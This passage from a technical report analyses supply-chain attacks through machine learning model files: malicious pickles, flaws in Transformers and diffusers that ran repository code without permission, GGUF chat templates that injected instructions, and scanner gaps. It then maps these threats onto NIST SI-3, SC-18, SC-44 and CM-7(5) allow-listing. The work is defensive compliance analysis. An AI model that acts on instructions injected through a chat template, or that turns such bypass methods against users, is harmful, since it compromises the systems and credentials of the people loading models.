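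Skops, a format for models from the scikit-learn library, had similar problems. Before loading a file, Skops lists any untrusted types in it for the user to approve. In two of the three flaws that Digregorio and colleagues found, the name the user saw could differ from the function that ran. In the third, if the file wasn't a valid ZIP archive, a feature that generates model descriptions switched to a pickle-based loader without notifying the user. Skops fixed the first two flaws in version 0.12.0 and the third in 0.13.0. The researchers uploaded test files for all three flaws to Hugging Face, with permission. The hub labeled two of the files "Safe" because none of its scanners supported the Skops format.

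Labels like these affect how comfortable people feel loading models. Digregorio and colleagues showed short loading scripts to 53 people who had shared or loaded models and asked how comfortable they would be running them. With Keras safe mode off, the average was 4.5 out of 10, and 44 people worried about code execution. With it on, the average was 7.8 and only eight people worried. For PyTorch's weights-only mode, the average rose only from 5.9 to 7.0, although that mode seems to be the stronger protection. The sample was small and not random, but the difference is large enough to suggest that a setting called "safe" reassures people more than it should.

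The Keras and Skops flaws show that using JSON instead of pickle isn't enough to make a format safe. Digregorio and colleagues argue that a format that can express more also gives an attacker more to exploit. The flaws don't show that safetensors is unsafe, because the researchers left safetensors and GGUF for future research, and the names in a safetensors header never become Python objects.

### Repository code that ran without permission

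Hugging Face publishes two popular libraries for loading models: Transformers, for language models and other common types, and diffusers, for models that generate images, video and audio. Both are supposed to refuse to run code from a model's repository unless the user sets trust_remote_code to true. In 2026 researchers found several flaws that let the code run anyway, whatever format the weights were in.

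Pluto Security disclosed one of these flaws, CVE-2026-4372, on June 4. A setting in a model's configuration file could point to another repository, and Transformers would download and run that repository's code during a normal load. According to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026), the attack worked even against organizations that followed Hugging Face's security advice.

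Sources disagree about which older versions are vulnerable. Tarre (2026), in *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code*, gives Pluto's range, 4.56.0 through 5.2.x. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-42943 · Hugging Face · Huggingface/Transformers* (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0. Hugging Face released the fix in 5.3.0 on March 3 without mentioning the flaw, so for three months users had no particular reason to hurry to update. Around the time of the disclosure, people were still downloading vulnerable versions seven to eight million times a week.

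A second, simpler flaw in Transformers involved how version 5.2.0 handled LightGlue, a model that matches points between images, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2026). The library let the trust_remote_code setting in the model's own configuration file override the user's choice, so a malicious model could run code without the user's permission.

*FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, July 27, 2026) described three vulnerabilities in diffusers, which has about seven million downloads a month. All three arose because diffusers checked for repository code while downloading a model but loaded the code in a later step. If the loading step found code that the download check had missed, that code ran.

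CVE-2026-44827 came from a mistake in how the diffusers library built a file name. When the user hadn't asked for custom code, the loading step still looked for a file with a default name and ran it if it existed, but the download check ignored that file. The model then worked normally, so the user would have noticed nothing. Debian's *CVE-2026-44827* lists diffusers 0.37.0 as affected.

CVE-2026-45804 arose because diffusers fetched and checked a repository's configuration file before fetching the rest of the repository. If an attacker changed the repository between the two requests, diffusers loaded code it had never checked. The gap was only about 0.3 seconds, so an attack on one particular person would almost certainly fail. But the owner of a popular repository could repeatedly make a brief change and catch a small share of the people downloading it. Users can prevent this by requesting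 a specific commit, so that both requests get the same version.

CVE-2026-44513 covers three more variants, reported by the GitHub user Vancir. In two of them, someone loaded a model from a folder on their own computer. Diffusers had nothing to download, so it skipped the check. This is a problem for organizations that download models on one machine, inspect them, and then load them from a local copy. That procedure is normally safer than loading straight from the hub, but here it removed a protection. The vulnerability affected Diffusers versions before 0.38.0, according to GCVE.

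Diffusers 0.38.0 fixes all three vulnerabilities by moving the check to the point where the library loads the code. Zaban and Shani date the release to April 30, while *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) dates it to May 1. The researchers don't report any attacks that used these flaws.

Zaban and Shani also found a similar timing problem in Transformers that affects users who have deliberately allowed repository code. In some cases, the library fetches the newest version of the code instead of the one the user approved, prints a warning, and runs it anyway. Hugging Face has acknowledged the problem. Reviewing a model's code once is therefore of limited use unless the user also pins the version.

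### Do safe formats solve the problem?

Safetensors solves the pickle problem. None of the reverse shells in pickle files on Hugging Face could have run from a safetensors file. If the hub hosted only safetensors weights, scanners wouldn't have to classify calls to getattr as safe or malicious, and most of their false alarms on harmless models would disappear.

A safer weight format would have made much less difference to the attacks of 2026. The fake Privacy Filter relied on a script that people ran themselves, the cryptomining campaign on repository code, and the November GGUF models on chat templates. Attackers seem to be moving to places that the weight format doesn't protect. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, similarly says that newer formats keep code out of the model file but don't make the libraries that use the file safe.

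The rule against appended bytes stops an attacker from adding a program after the last array, but not from hiding one in the model's weights. Digregorio and colleagues cite research in which whole malware programs fit inside the weights without making the model noticeably worse. A safetensors loader can't detect this because any bytes can be valid numbers, so a file that passes every check in the loader may still contain malware. The hidden program does nothing until other code extracts it, so the attacker still needs repository code, a script or a user who can be tricked.

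Repository code is the largest remaining gap, and users can usually close it by choosing models that an installed library already supports. This works only if the setting that refuses repository code works, which requires keeping Transformers and diffusers up to date. Digregorio and colleagues found signs that many people don't update. After the release of Keras 3.9, some Keras 2 releases from 2023 still had far more downloads than most versions of Keras 3. If a model needs its own code, someone has to read that code, because a safer weights format offers little reassurance about it.

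### Converting pickle files

Many older models exist only as pickle files, so a user who wants safetensors has to convert them. A converter has to load the pickle first, which can run any malicious code in it. Dahlgren and colleagues found that Hugging Face's conversion script loaded PyTorch files with no restrictions, even though its documentation described the resulting file as safe. They suggested switching to weights-only loading or removing the script. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation message instead.

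Hugging Face's online conversion service has to open pickle files from strangers. Casey and colleagues report that HiddenLayer researchers showed in February 2024 how an attacker could hijack the service with a malicious model. The service is an attractive target because so many people depend on it. It accounted for 95.7% of the commits that added safetensors files in the 1,032 repositories that Casey and colleagues followed.

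Weights-only loading makes conversion much safer and is enough for most models. If it rejects a file, the user can convert the file on an isolated machine with no passwords or network connection, then copy out only the safetensors file. A payload may run on that machine, but the safetensors file can contain only arrays and labels. Copying the rest of the folder removes this protection.

Conversion can also damage a model. Some owners reported crashes and poorer results, and one developer found that the converted file behaved like the original model instead of the refined version. One possible cause is that some models use the same array in two places, which safetensors handles differently from PyTorch. Hugging Face's tool compares the outputs of the two versions, but not the intermediate values. Casey and colleagues found real discussion in only 27 of more than 43,000 conversion requests,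 and people are more likely to comment when something goes wrong. So nobody knows how often conversion fails, and users should run both versions on the same inputs before relying on the converted one.

Some pickle files contain more than arrays. A YOLO file, for example, may hold the complete model as Python objects, so after conversion the user needs a compatible version of the right library to rebuild the model's structure. The converted file also has a different hash from the original, so the user can no longer check it against a hash released by the publisher and needs to record which pickle it came from. The old pickle should not stay in the folder people load models from, because a program that looks for the older file name may open it instead of the new file.

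## Whether SI-3 malicious code protection covers model files

SI-3 requires organizations to scan files from outside sources, and it makes no exception for model files. But it doesn't require the scanner to be able to parse every format. An agency could run an ordinary antivirus program on every model it downloads and appear to meet the control, even if the program can't parse pickle files. It is less clear whether an assessor should accept that.

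### The text of the control

The glossary of NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* defines malicious code as software or firmware "intended to perform an unauthorized process" that harms a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Examples include viruses, worms, Trojan horses and any other "code-based entity that infects a host".

This definition does not depend on file format. A pickle's instructions are a program for the pickle machine, so a pickle that opens a reverse shell is malicious code. A harmless YOLO model that calls getattr falls outside the definition because nobody intended it to cause harm.

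SI-3 has four lettered clauses. Open Security Architecture's *SI-03 Malicious Code Protection* reproduces the beginning of the text. Clause a requires protection at the system's entry and exit points to "detect and eradicate malicious code". The organization can choose signature-based protection, which recognizes known malware, or non-signature-based protection, which looks for suspicious features or behavior. It can also use both.

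NIST's examples of entry and exit points include firewalls, proxy servers, mail servers, workstations and notebook computers, so a laptop that an analyst uses to try out a model counts as one. The examples don't include a GPU server that downloads models directly, but files clearly enter the system there.

According to CSF Tools' *SI-3*, non-signature-based detection used to be a separate enhancement, SI-3(7), and is now one of the options in the base control. An organization may therefore choose signature-based detection alone. This choice matters a great deal for models because no signature will match a newly written payload.

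Clause b requires automatic updates to the protection. For a model scanner, this would include new lists of dangerous functions and fixes like Picklescan's for broken pickles.

Clause c requires the organization to scan the whole system at a frequency it sets, and to scan files from external sources in real time "as the files are downloaded, opened, or executed". The organization chooses whether to run the real-time scans at the endpoint (the user's machine or a server), at the network's entry and exit points, or both. When a scan detects malicious code, the protection must block it, quarantine it or take another action the organization has chosen, and alert the people the organization has named.

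The word "opened" matters for pickle files because a user who opens one to load a model may not know that this also executes code. A scan when the file is opened can still stop the payload if it finishes before the loader starts reading.

Scanning only at the network boundary is weaker because hub downloads normally travel over an encrypted connection, and a scanner there can't read the file unless the organization decrypts the traffic. NIST addresses this under a different control, SI-4. Its enhancement SI-4(10) requires organizations to make selected encrypted traffic visible to their monitoring tools.

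Periodic scans can find models that seemed harmless when they arrived, such as Mir2k's GGUF files. Once an antivirus company learns of the files and adds their hashes to its signatures, the next full scan will find them, but only if it includes the folders and internal registries where the organization keeps its models.

Clause d requires the organization to address false positives and their possible effect on the system's availability. This is a bigger problem for models than for most other files because some model scanners flag so many harmless ones, and automatic quarantine could easily take a working model out of service. NIST does not specify how many false positives are acceptable. If the organization exempted the model folder from scanning, files from outside would go unscanned and it would no longer meet clause c. It can instead have someone review the alarms or ask the publisher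 for a safetensors version.

This wording dates from 2020 and is still current. NIST's list of changes in Release 5.2.0 doesn't include SI-3 or the two related controls discussed below, SC-18 and SC-44.

### Three model files under SI-3

The table shows how the control applies to a pickle file with a payload, a safetensors file that an attacker published alongside malicious Python code, and a GGUF file with a Windows program after its last array.

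| Part of SI-3 | Pickle with a payload | Safetensors file with malicious repository code | GGUF file with a program appended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of malicious code | Covers the payload | Covers the Python files, while the weights are clean | Covers the appended program, but perhaps not the chat template |
| Scan on download | Works if the scanner can read pickle instructions | Works if the scan includes the Python files and recognizes the script | Works if the scanner looks past the last array and recognizes the program |
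| Scan on opening | Last chance, since loading runs the payload | Last chance, since the loader runs the Python files | Not the last chance, since the program can't run until something extracts it |
| Action on detection | Block the model file | Block the repository code, since blocking the weights alone achieves nothing | Block the model file and search for extracted copies |
| False positives | Common with some model scanners | Depend on how the scanner judges Python code | Few for an exact match with a known trojan |

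SI-3 applies to both the safetensors file and the Python script that accompanies it, because both come from outside the organization. An organization that thinks of a model as its weights could easily scan the safetensors file and forget the script. Antivirus programs can read Python, which is plain text, but they may not recognize a new script as harmful. If the library fetches newer code when the user loads the model, the new files need to be scanned too.

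The third file fits the control well. NIST explains that malicious code may be inside compressed or hidden files, or concealed in other files by steganography (hiding one message inside another). Mir2k's compressed trojan at the end of a GGUF file closely matches that description. The trojan also becomes easier to detect later, because the attack has to turn it back into an ordinary Windows program before it can run. A real-time scan could catch it then, even if an earlier scan of the model missed it.

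The chat template is harder to classify. The PowerShell line in Mir2k's template is a command, so an assessor could reasonably call it malicious code. The term would fit less well if a template asked an agent in plain English to download and run something. The result for the victim might be the same, but the template would contain only a request to a language model.

### What the enhancements add

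CSF Tools lists only the base SI-3 control in the low, moderate and high baselines, so agencies get enhancements only if they add them. NIST has withdrawn or moved six of the original ten enhancements, leaving four.

SI-3(4) allows updates to malicious code protection only when a privileged user directs them. For a model scanner, this could stop a data scientist from adding a dangerous function to the approved list to get a model to load.

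SI-3(6) is probably the most useful of the four for model files. Under it, the organization introduces harmless code into the system, then checks that the protection detects it and that someone receives a report. An agency could use a pickle that only writes a text file, like the one ReversingLabs made to test Picklescan.

Protect AI tested popular antivirus products with a more realistic file. It put an undisguised reverse shell in a model made with XGBoost, a machine learning library, and added the word "meterpreter", the name of a well-known attack tool, to make the file easier to detect. An agency running the same test would have to replace the reverse shell with something harmless. It should also test a Python file and a GGUF file, since a scanner that handles pickle may skip both.

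An antivirus program that misses the test file might still catch a real attack, because a signature-based program is unlikely to have a signature for a harmless payload. But the agency would learn that its protection doesn't stop unfamiliar code in a model file, and could then decide whether it needs a model scanner.

SI-3(8) instead calls for detecting unauthorized operating-system commands at the kernel, the core of the operating system. The organization lists the commands, and the protection can issue a warning, log the command or prevent it. NIST also includes commands that are normal in themselves but suspicious in context.

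This could work well for model files because it doesn't depend on how the attacker hides the payload. A program that loads weights rarely needs to start a command shell, so a rule against starting one could stop many pickle payloads and malicious repository scripts. It would be less effective against the GGUF attack, in which users paste the command into PowerShell themselves. Payloads that steal data using only Python functions might also get through if they never issue a listed command.

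SI-3(10) requires organizations to analyze malicious code and use the results in incident response and in fixing flaws. They can reverse-engineer the code or run it and observe its behavior. This helps mainly after someone has found a malicious model. After JFrog's analysis of the ARTEX models, for instance, an agency that had loaded one of them would know to check its connections to Hugging Face.

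### Mobile code and detonation chambers

SC-18, the control on mobile code, may suit pickle files better than SI-3 does. NIST's glossary defines mobile code as programs, or parts of programs, that come from remote systems over a network and run locally "without explicit installation or execution by the recipient". A pickle model fits this description because someone who loads it has downloaded a file and asked for its weights, but hasn't explicitly run a program.

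An organization must define which mobile code and mobile code technologies are acceptable, then authorize, monitor and control their use. An agency could declare safetensors acceptable and pickle unacceptable. Any pickle file, malicious or not, would then need special approval, so the agency would not have to work out why a model calls getattr.

There is a good precedent in the first enhancement, SC-18(1), under which NIST describes blocking word-processing files with macros (small programs inside a document) if the organization considers the macros unacceptable. A pickle model is similar, since most of the file is content and a small part is code. Three other enhancements also apply easily to models:

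- SC-18(3) prevents the download and execution of unacceptable mobile code, which could include all pickle files.
- SC-18(4) prevents mobile code from running automatically in chosen applications. Weights-only loading and a refusal to run repository code would both help with this.
- SC-18(5) allows mobile code to run only in confined virtual machines, which would limit the damage from a malicious model.

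The other two example files don't fit the glossary's definition as well. Repository code comes over the network, but if the user has turned on trust_remote_code, an agency could argue that the user has explicitly agreed to run it. That argument fails when a flaw in the library lets the code run without permission, as happened with Transformers and diffusers in 2026. The appended GGUF program may fall outside the definition because it runs only after someone executes a command. The logic in a chat template fits better because the program that runs the model interprets it automatically.

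The main weakness of SC-18 is that each organization writes its own definitions of acceptable and unacceptable mobile code. NIST's examples of mobile code technologies are Java applets, JavaScript, HTML5, WebGL and VBScript, most of which run in a web browser. An agency that copied this list into its policy would have no rule about pickle. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the nonprofit research organization MITRE, lists SC-18 only in the moderate and high baselines, so a low-impact system can omit it.

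SC-44 requires a detonation chamber, an isolated environment where the organization can open suspicious files and see what they do. NIST mentions email attachments, untrusted applications and web addresses, but the chamber would work just as well for model files. The control is meant to identify malicious code quickly and keep it from reaching users.

Ali and Case's survey was essentially a large detonation chamber for models. It found 41 malicious models, at least ten of which Hugging Face's scanners had not flagged at the time of the scan. Eight of the ten came from one account, which named its repositories "pickle-scanner-bypass". These eight were a day old and had no downloads, so they are better evidence of gaps in the scanners than of danger to the public.

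A chamber has to test each of the three example files differently. Loading the pickle is enough to trigger its payload, unless the payload waits for a particular date or input. The tester has to allow code from the safetensors repository to run if the real system allows it, because otherwise the malicious script never runs. For the GGUF file, the tester has to ask the model a question and notice the strange PowerShell line in its answer, because loading the file and recording what it does would reveal nothing. An agency that uses a chamber built for email attachments would probably not question the model.

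### What antivirus programs detect in model files

There is little published evidence on whether ordinary antivirus programs detect malicious model files, and most of it is discouraging. ClamAV missed all five malicious pickles in the small test by Ohayon and colleagues, and neither ClamAV nor VirusTotal scored higher than Fickling on their full collection. Antivirus programs also did not flag the GGUF files with the Windows trojan.

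OPSWAT, a security company, describes a malicious pickle that no engine on VirusTotal detected. The attacker had hidden the code in several layers, which unpacked one after another as the model loaded. OPSWAT cites this as a reason to use its own product, which runs files in a sandbox and combines Fickling with the company's own tools for reading model formats. The sample shows that antivirus programs can miss malicious model files, but one example from a company selling a solution is weak evidence of how often they do.

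Cisco announced that it would scan every public file uploaded to Hugging Face with an updated version of ClamAV, with detection tailored to AI files. Hugging Face's statement that ClamAV doesn't cover pickle exploits predates this version and may not apply to it. The hub's 2-gigabyte limit on virus scans may still apply. Cisco's announcement concerns scans on the hub, so an agency that runs its own copy of ClamAV should check whether it has the same detection.

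Cisco has also added protection against malicious Hugging Face files to Secure Endpoint, its antivirus product for individual machines. Existing customers receive it automatically. The product blocks known malicious files when a program reads or writes them, which is almost exactly what clause c of SI-3 describes. Ordinary antivirus software can therefore block some malicious model files, but only after somebody has discovered that they are malicious.

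Many antivirus programs also watch running programs, so a product that finds nothing wrong with a pickle might still stop the reverse shell when it starts. None of the file scans above measured this. Stopping the shell would be useful, but it is a poor substitute for stopping the file, since a payload can copy a password in less than a second.

### NIST's overlay for AI systems

NIST could settle much of the uncertainty by explaining how SI-3 applies to models. It has been working on overlays for AI systems since 2025, but what it has published barely addresses this question.

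The fullest text is a discussion draft by NIST (2026), an annotated outline for a workshop on January 14. It covers predictive AI, using equipment failure forecasting and job applicant screening as examples. The outline adapts eleven controls and enhancements as samples, including SI-3(8), the enhancement on unauthorized commands.

The adapted version addresses system commands in input data, which are a different danger from malicious model files. NIST recommends that software check the data it takes in for these commands, just as programs check for SQL injection (database commands hidden in ordinary input). In the hiring example, an applicant could hide such a command in a résumé. NIST adds that even a command that can't run may help an attacker refine the next attempt. The discussion mentions malicious code in general, but not loading a model file, pickle or code published beside the weights.

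SI-3 itself appears only in a list of further controls that NIST might include, and SC-18 and SC-44 aren't on that list. In the overlay, NIST assumes that the organization has already implemented the moderate baseline, which includes SI-3, so this placement doesn't mean that NIST considers the control irrelevant to models. In the entry for SI-3(8), NIST also notes that protection against malicious code may already exist. But NIST describes that protection as addressing "specific IT-related threats" and doesn't warn organizations that an ordinary virus scanner may be unable to read a model.

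Two other sample controls, RA-5 and CM-2, are more relevant to malicious model files. For RA-5, which covers vulnerability scanning, NIST recommends scans when the system goes into service, after significant changes to the model, and at regular intervals. It also asks organizations to adapt their scanning tools to machine learning libraries and model files. For CM-2, NIST includes those libraries and the model's configuration in the baseline, the record of what the system should contain. Both controls could help an agency notice that it has a version of Transformers that runs repository code without permission, but they would not identify a payload in a pickle, because RA-5 covers weaknesses in software and a malicious file can use a loader as its designers intended.

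The overlays are also late. NIST originally aimed to publish a draft for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, NIST moved the first drafts to the third quarter, which ended in June 2026, and planned to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. The later parts would cover generative AI, AI agents and AI developers.

NIST had not posted such a draft by October 20, 2026, when it last updated the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. The latest document there was still the January outline. The update changed the project's name from COSAiS to COSIS because an executive order of September 29 told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The project's scope includes model weights and configuration settings, so a later draft may well cover model files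 directly, though NIST doesn't require organizations to use the overlays.

### SAFE-AI's map of threats and controls

MITRE's guide goes further than NIST's outline, though it isn't an official government position. Kressel and colleagues identify 100 controls that matter especially for AI systems. They divide each system into its environment, its AI platform (the software), its models and its data, and mark SI-3 as relevant to all four. This is fairly direct support for applying SI-3 to model files.

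The guide is less consistent when it matches controls to particular threats. A malicious pickle from a public hub could fall under at least three of its headings, each with different controls for the model:

| Threat in SAFE-AI | Controls listed for AI models |
|---|---|
| Backdoor and malware insertion | SC-28, SI-3, SI-4 and SI-7 |
| Insecure deserialization | SI-10 |
| Supply chain infiltration and unvetted changes to the model | PM-30 and seven controls from the supply chain family |

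Kressel and colleagues' row for insecure deserialization, the standard name for the pickle problem, omits SI-3 but includes SI-10, which requires a system to check that its input is valid. For the AI platform, they add only SC-5, which protects against attempts to overload a system. Their description of the threat mainly covers rule-based systems and prompts that manipulate language models. It recommends strict checks on any data that contains procedures, which would include a pickle, but doesn't describe how loading a model can run code.

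An agency that looked up only "insecure deserialization" would therefore miss the control on malicious code. It should use the controls from all three rows, because the headings describe different aspects of the same attack.

The guide's interview questions about model tampering also have a weakness. Assessors ask how the organization checks the weights under SI-10, and the expected answer includes hashes. A hash can show that the file hasn't changed since someone recorded the hash, but if the publisher uploaded a malicious file, its hash will still match.

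For SI-3, Kressel and colleagues give assessors questions about real-time scans, updates, false alarms and hidden code in models. They also ask how the platform scans for prompt injection, meaning instructions that an attacker inserts into a language model's input. This goes beyond the usual meaning of malicious code, but it would help with the GGUF attack, in which the chat template inserted such instructions. An assessor who asked these questions might find that nobody had inspected the template.

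### Should a system pass if its scanner can't read models?

SI-3 can be read broadly enough to cover model files. The control covers files from external sources, which include models from Hugging Face. NIST defines malicious code by its purpose and effect, and expects to find it in compressed and hidden files. The text doesn't limit the control to Windows programs or email attachments. On this reading, agencies don't need a new control for model files and should already be scanning them with effective tools.

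On a narrower reading, an agency can meet SI-3 with antivirus software that can't parse model files. The control requires protection in certain places, with certain settings, but it sets no minimum detection rate and doesn't list the formats a scanner must parse. The agency may choose signature-based protection alone. If its antivirus program updates itself, scans each download and sends alerts to the right people, an assessor can mark every clause as met. Failing the system because the program can't parse pickle would add a requirement that NIST didn't write.

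The sample answers in SAFE-AI lend some support to this second view. Kressel and colleagues let the organization state that its tools can scan "[all/certain] types of files", and that they do or don't cover compressed files and hidden code. An agency could answer "certain" and "not including" and still follow the template. The guide doesn't tell the assessor to fail such a system, but the answer records the gap where the authorizing official can see it.

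The broad reading is more convincing about which files the control covers. The narrow reading is correct that the text sets no standard for how well a scanner must work, but it gives too little weight to the purpose stated in clause a, to "detect and eradicate malicious code". A program that treats a pickle as meaningless bytes has scanned it only in a technical sense. Password-protected archives raise the same problem, and few security officers would let one through just because the virus scanner could not open it.

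NIST also says that when detection tools can't find malicious code, organizations rely on other controls, such as secure coding, configuration management, trusted procurement and monitoring. A supporter of the narrow reading could cite this as NIST's admission that SI-3 has limits. Even so, an agency that knows its antivirus program can't read pickle should be able to name the other controls that protect it, such as a rule under SC-18 that permits only safetensors.

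An agency can avoid most of the argument by being specific when it fills in the control's blanks. It can choose both kinds of protection, name a model scanner in its security plan, and include repository code and chat templates in the scan. It also needs its own rule for files the scanner can't read, because clause c of SI-3 requires blocking, quarantine or another action only when the protection detects malicious code. The results of eBay's benchmark suggest that rejecting unread files is safer.

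## Whether software allow-listing covers model files

SI-3 relies on detecting malicious code, whereas allow-listing blocks everything that has not been approved, so it can stop previously unseen attacks. But most allow-lists control which programs can start, and a malicious pickle runs inside a program that has already started, usually an approved copy of Python. An organization usually has to extend its list to cover model files, and the federal allow-listing control is vague about whether this is required.

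### What CM-7(5) requires

Under CM-7(5), an organization identifies the software programs that may run on a system, enforces a "deny-all, permit-by-exception policy" and reviews the list at intervals it sets. CM-7(4), the weaker alternative, allows every program except those on a forbidden list. FedRAMP, which authorizes cloud services for federal use, applies CM-7(5) to moderate- and high-impact services. According to Cloudaware's *CM-7(5) Authorized Software*, providers of these services must review the list at least quarterly or when something changes.

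The list can cover parts of programs as well as whole programs. NIST explains that organizations may break programs down and monitor the parts, including scripts, application modules, programming interfaces and dynamic link libraries (shared code that programs load as they run). This is only a suggestion, so an agency could approve Python as a single program without clearly violating the control's wording.

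In NIST's *Guide to Application Whitelisting*, Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone (2015) recommend that an allow-list identify files by a combination of digital signatures and hashes. A folder path is weak unless only administrators can write to the folder, and an attacker can copy a file's name or match its size. They also recommend trying a product first in audit mode, which logs unapproved programs but lets them run. A server accidentally left in audit mode would record a cryptocurrency miner without stopping it.

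The guide excludes allow-lists for mobile code, which is arguably the category that fits pickle best.

### An approved Python opens an unapproved pickle

On Red Hat Enterprise Linux and related systems, the program fapolicyd can enforce an allow-list. It treats software installed by the system's package manager as trusted, according to Red Hat's *Blocking and allowing applications by using fapolicyd*. Administrators can add other files to its trust database. fapolicyd applies the first matching rule in its list. Oracle's *Managing Policies* includes a sample list of 14 rules.

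The table shows how those rules apply when an ordinary user loads a malicious PyTorch file without restrictions. Python and PyTorch are in the trust database, but the model is not.

| Step | What fapolicyd checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The user starts Python | Whether the program is trusted | Allowed |
| Python opens PyTorch's libraries and Python files | Whether each file is trusted | Allowed |
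| Python opens the model file | Nothing specific, since a ZIP archive is neither a library nor a script. The last rule lets anyone open any other file | Allowed |
| The pickle machine calls a dangerous function | Nothing, because the function belongs to Python, which is already running | No decision |
| The payload reads a file of passwords and sends it away | Only the opening of the file, under the same last rule | Allowed |
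| The payload starts a command shell | Whether the shell is trusted, which it normally is | Allowed |
| The payload starts a miner it has downloaded | Whether the miner is trusted | Blocked |

The allow-list does not check the payload itself. It can still stop the attack when the payload starts a new program, but a reverse shell often needs only the shell that came with the operating system, and a payload that steals passwords may not need another program at all. Sedgewick and colleagues note a similar limit in most of these products, which check files in storage but do not protect them from being altered or exploited in memory.

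Oracle's rules would have worked much better against the 2026 cryptomining campaign. They block untrusted Python files from being opened, so the malicious repository code should have failed before it could install anything. Even if that code had run, the miner would still have been an untrusted program. The rules also cover compiled Python, which runs on Python's main virtual machine, but they don't mention pickle, which has its own smaller virtual machine.

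### Products that check scripts and libraries

Windows has a similar system, App Control for Business. Microsoft's *Script enforcement with App Control for Business* explains that the program running a script has to check whether App Control allows it and then enforce the result. PowerShell does this, but many Python engines don't. If an organization allows one of those engines to run, it implicitly allows every script that the engine runs. App Control would therefore not stop the engine from running malicious repository code, let alone loading a malicious pickle.

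Allow-listing would have been more useful against Mir2k's GGUF models, which gave users instructions to paste a command into PowerShell. App Control puts interactive PowerShell into a restricted mode, which might have made the command fail. It should also have blocked the extracted trojan as an unapproved program.

Carbon Black App Control pairs file extensions with the programs that interpret them. In the standard rules that VMware lists, the rule for Python scripts is on by default for Linux and Mac but off for Windows. Once a rule covers a script type, the product can block unapproved scripts of that type on computers with medium or high enforcement. None of the standard rules covers model files. Administrators can write their own rules, so pairing common pickle extensions with Python seems possible, but such a rule would miss a pickle with an unusual extension.

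Coverage can also depend on the Python version. Arctic Wolf's *Device policy* describes a setting that controls Python scripts for versions 2.7 and 3.0 to 3.8. Python 3.8 dates from 2019, so an organization with a newer version should check whether the setting applies to it.

Linux now offers a more general solution. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check*, an interpreter can check with the kernel whether the system would allow a file to execute, and it should do so for all files that contain executable code "from the point of view of the interpreter". A pickle fits that description. But Python's pickle module would have to request the check, because the kernel can't detect by itself that Python is about to treat a file as a program. Interpreters also ignore the result by default.

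### A defense rule that looks stricter than it is

The Department of Defense publishes configuration rules called Security Technical Implementation Guides, or STIGs. Its rule for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8, reproduced by STIG Viewer (2026), requires fapolicyd to block everything the list does not permit. STIGAView has the same requirement for version 9, and Tenable links the version 9 requirement for fapolicyd to CM-7(5).

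The sample output in both STIGs ends with a rule that denies every kind of access to every file. Taken literally, this would cover model files, because Python could not open a model file, or even a spreadsheet, unless an earlier rule allowed it. Tenable's copy warns that a bad configuration can make a system unusable and that fapolicyd can cause problems with containers, which many machine learning teams rely on.

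Administrators are therefore likely to keep the rule that lets anyone open ordinary files. A customer reported in Red Hat's issue tracker that the rules shipped with fapolicyd lack the final denial, and suggested adding it in a file numbered 99. But the permissive rule is in a file numbered 95, according to the copy of the project's instructions in Ecosyste.ms' *File Access Policy Daemon*. Fapolicyd applies the first rule that matches, so the new rule would never apply to a user opening a model. An assessor who checked only for the final denial would pass the system, even though a malicious pickle would still load.

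Another weakness of the STIGs' sample output is a rule that lets Python open any Python script, trusted or not. An administrator who copied that rule would allow repository code that Oracle's rules block.

### Four things a list can name

An organization can write its list at four levels, and each level stops different attacks:

| The list names | What it stops | What it misses | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
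| Programs | Unapproved programs, such as a downloaded miner | Code that runs inside an approved program, and misuse of an approved shell | Changes with each software update, though approving a publisher's signature saves work |
| Libraries and scripts | Unapproved Python packages and repository code | Pickle instructions and chat templates | Changes whenever someone adds or updates a package |
| Whole model files, by hash | Models that nobody approved, and altered copies of approved ones | Malicious models that passed a poor review, and code the loader fetches from elsewhere | A new hash for every changed file |
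| Functions a pickle may call | Payloads that need any other function, even in an unfamiliar model | Harmful combinations of permitted functions, and attacks outside the pickle | Changes with the libraries, and some harmless models need exceptions |

An allow-list of programs is easiest to maintain on a server that does one job, and Sedgewick and colleagues consider allow-listing most practical on centrally managed machines with a consistent workload. The machines of a research team that tries several models a week and installs packages for each are close to the opposite. If the team has to wait for approval of every new package, it will ask for an exemption.

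An allow-list that covers libraries and scripts is the best additional control for repository code. It works even if a flaw in Transformers or diffusers bypasses the need for the user's permission, because the operating system blocks the file from being opened. It can fail if an administrator excludes the disk that holds the models. Recent versions of fapolicyd have an option to ignore busy data-only disks, and a model store seems like a natural candidate. According to the project's instructions, trusted interpreters, including Python, can then read and act on files there without any check.

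Hashing a whole model file doesn't depend on its format, so it works equally well for pickle, safetensors and GGUF. An allow-list of hashes would have detected the change when Mir2k replaced clean chat templates with malicious ones, provided someone had approved the earlier version. The list needs to include the configuration, templates and Python files as well as the weights.

Existing allow-listing tools can partly cover model files. An fapolicyd rule can match a file by its type, folder, trust status or SHA-256 hash, as Debian's manual and Oracle's examples show. An administrator could designate one folder for models and block the opening of untrusted files in it. But a user could still load a model from another folder unless the rules covered that too, and a rule against all untrusted ZIP archives would interfere with ordinary work.

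Large models also take time to hash. With hash checking on, fapolicyd computes a hash whenever it has no stored result for a file, and the program opening the file has to wait. Hashing a 140-gigabyte model at one gigabyte per second would take over two minutes. Checking only the size is faster, but an attacker can make a malicious file the same size as the original.

The list of functions is the only one of the four based on what a pickle does. PyTorch's weights-only mode and PickleBall both enforce such a list. An agency can reasonably include both under CM-7(5), because NIST suggests monitoring programs at the level of modules and programming interfaces. The operating system can't enforce this list because Python's internal function calls aren't visible to it.

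For most agencies, the best combination is probably an allow-list of libraries and scripts plus weights-only loading. These deal with repository code and most malicious pickles without requiring a separate decision about every model. Allow-listing model files by hash is worth the extra work on production servers, where models seldom change.

### Is a model file software?

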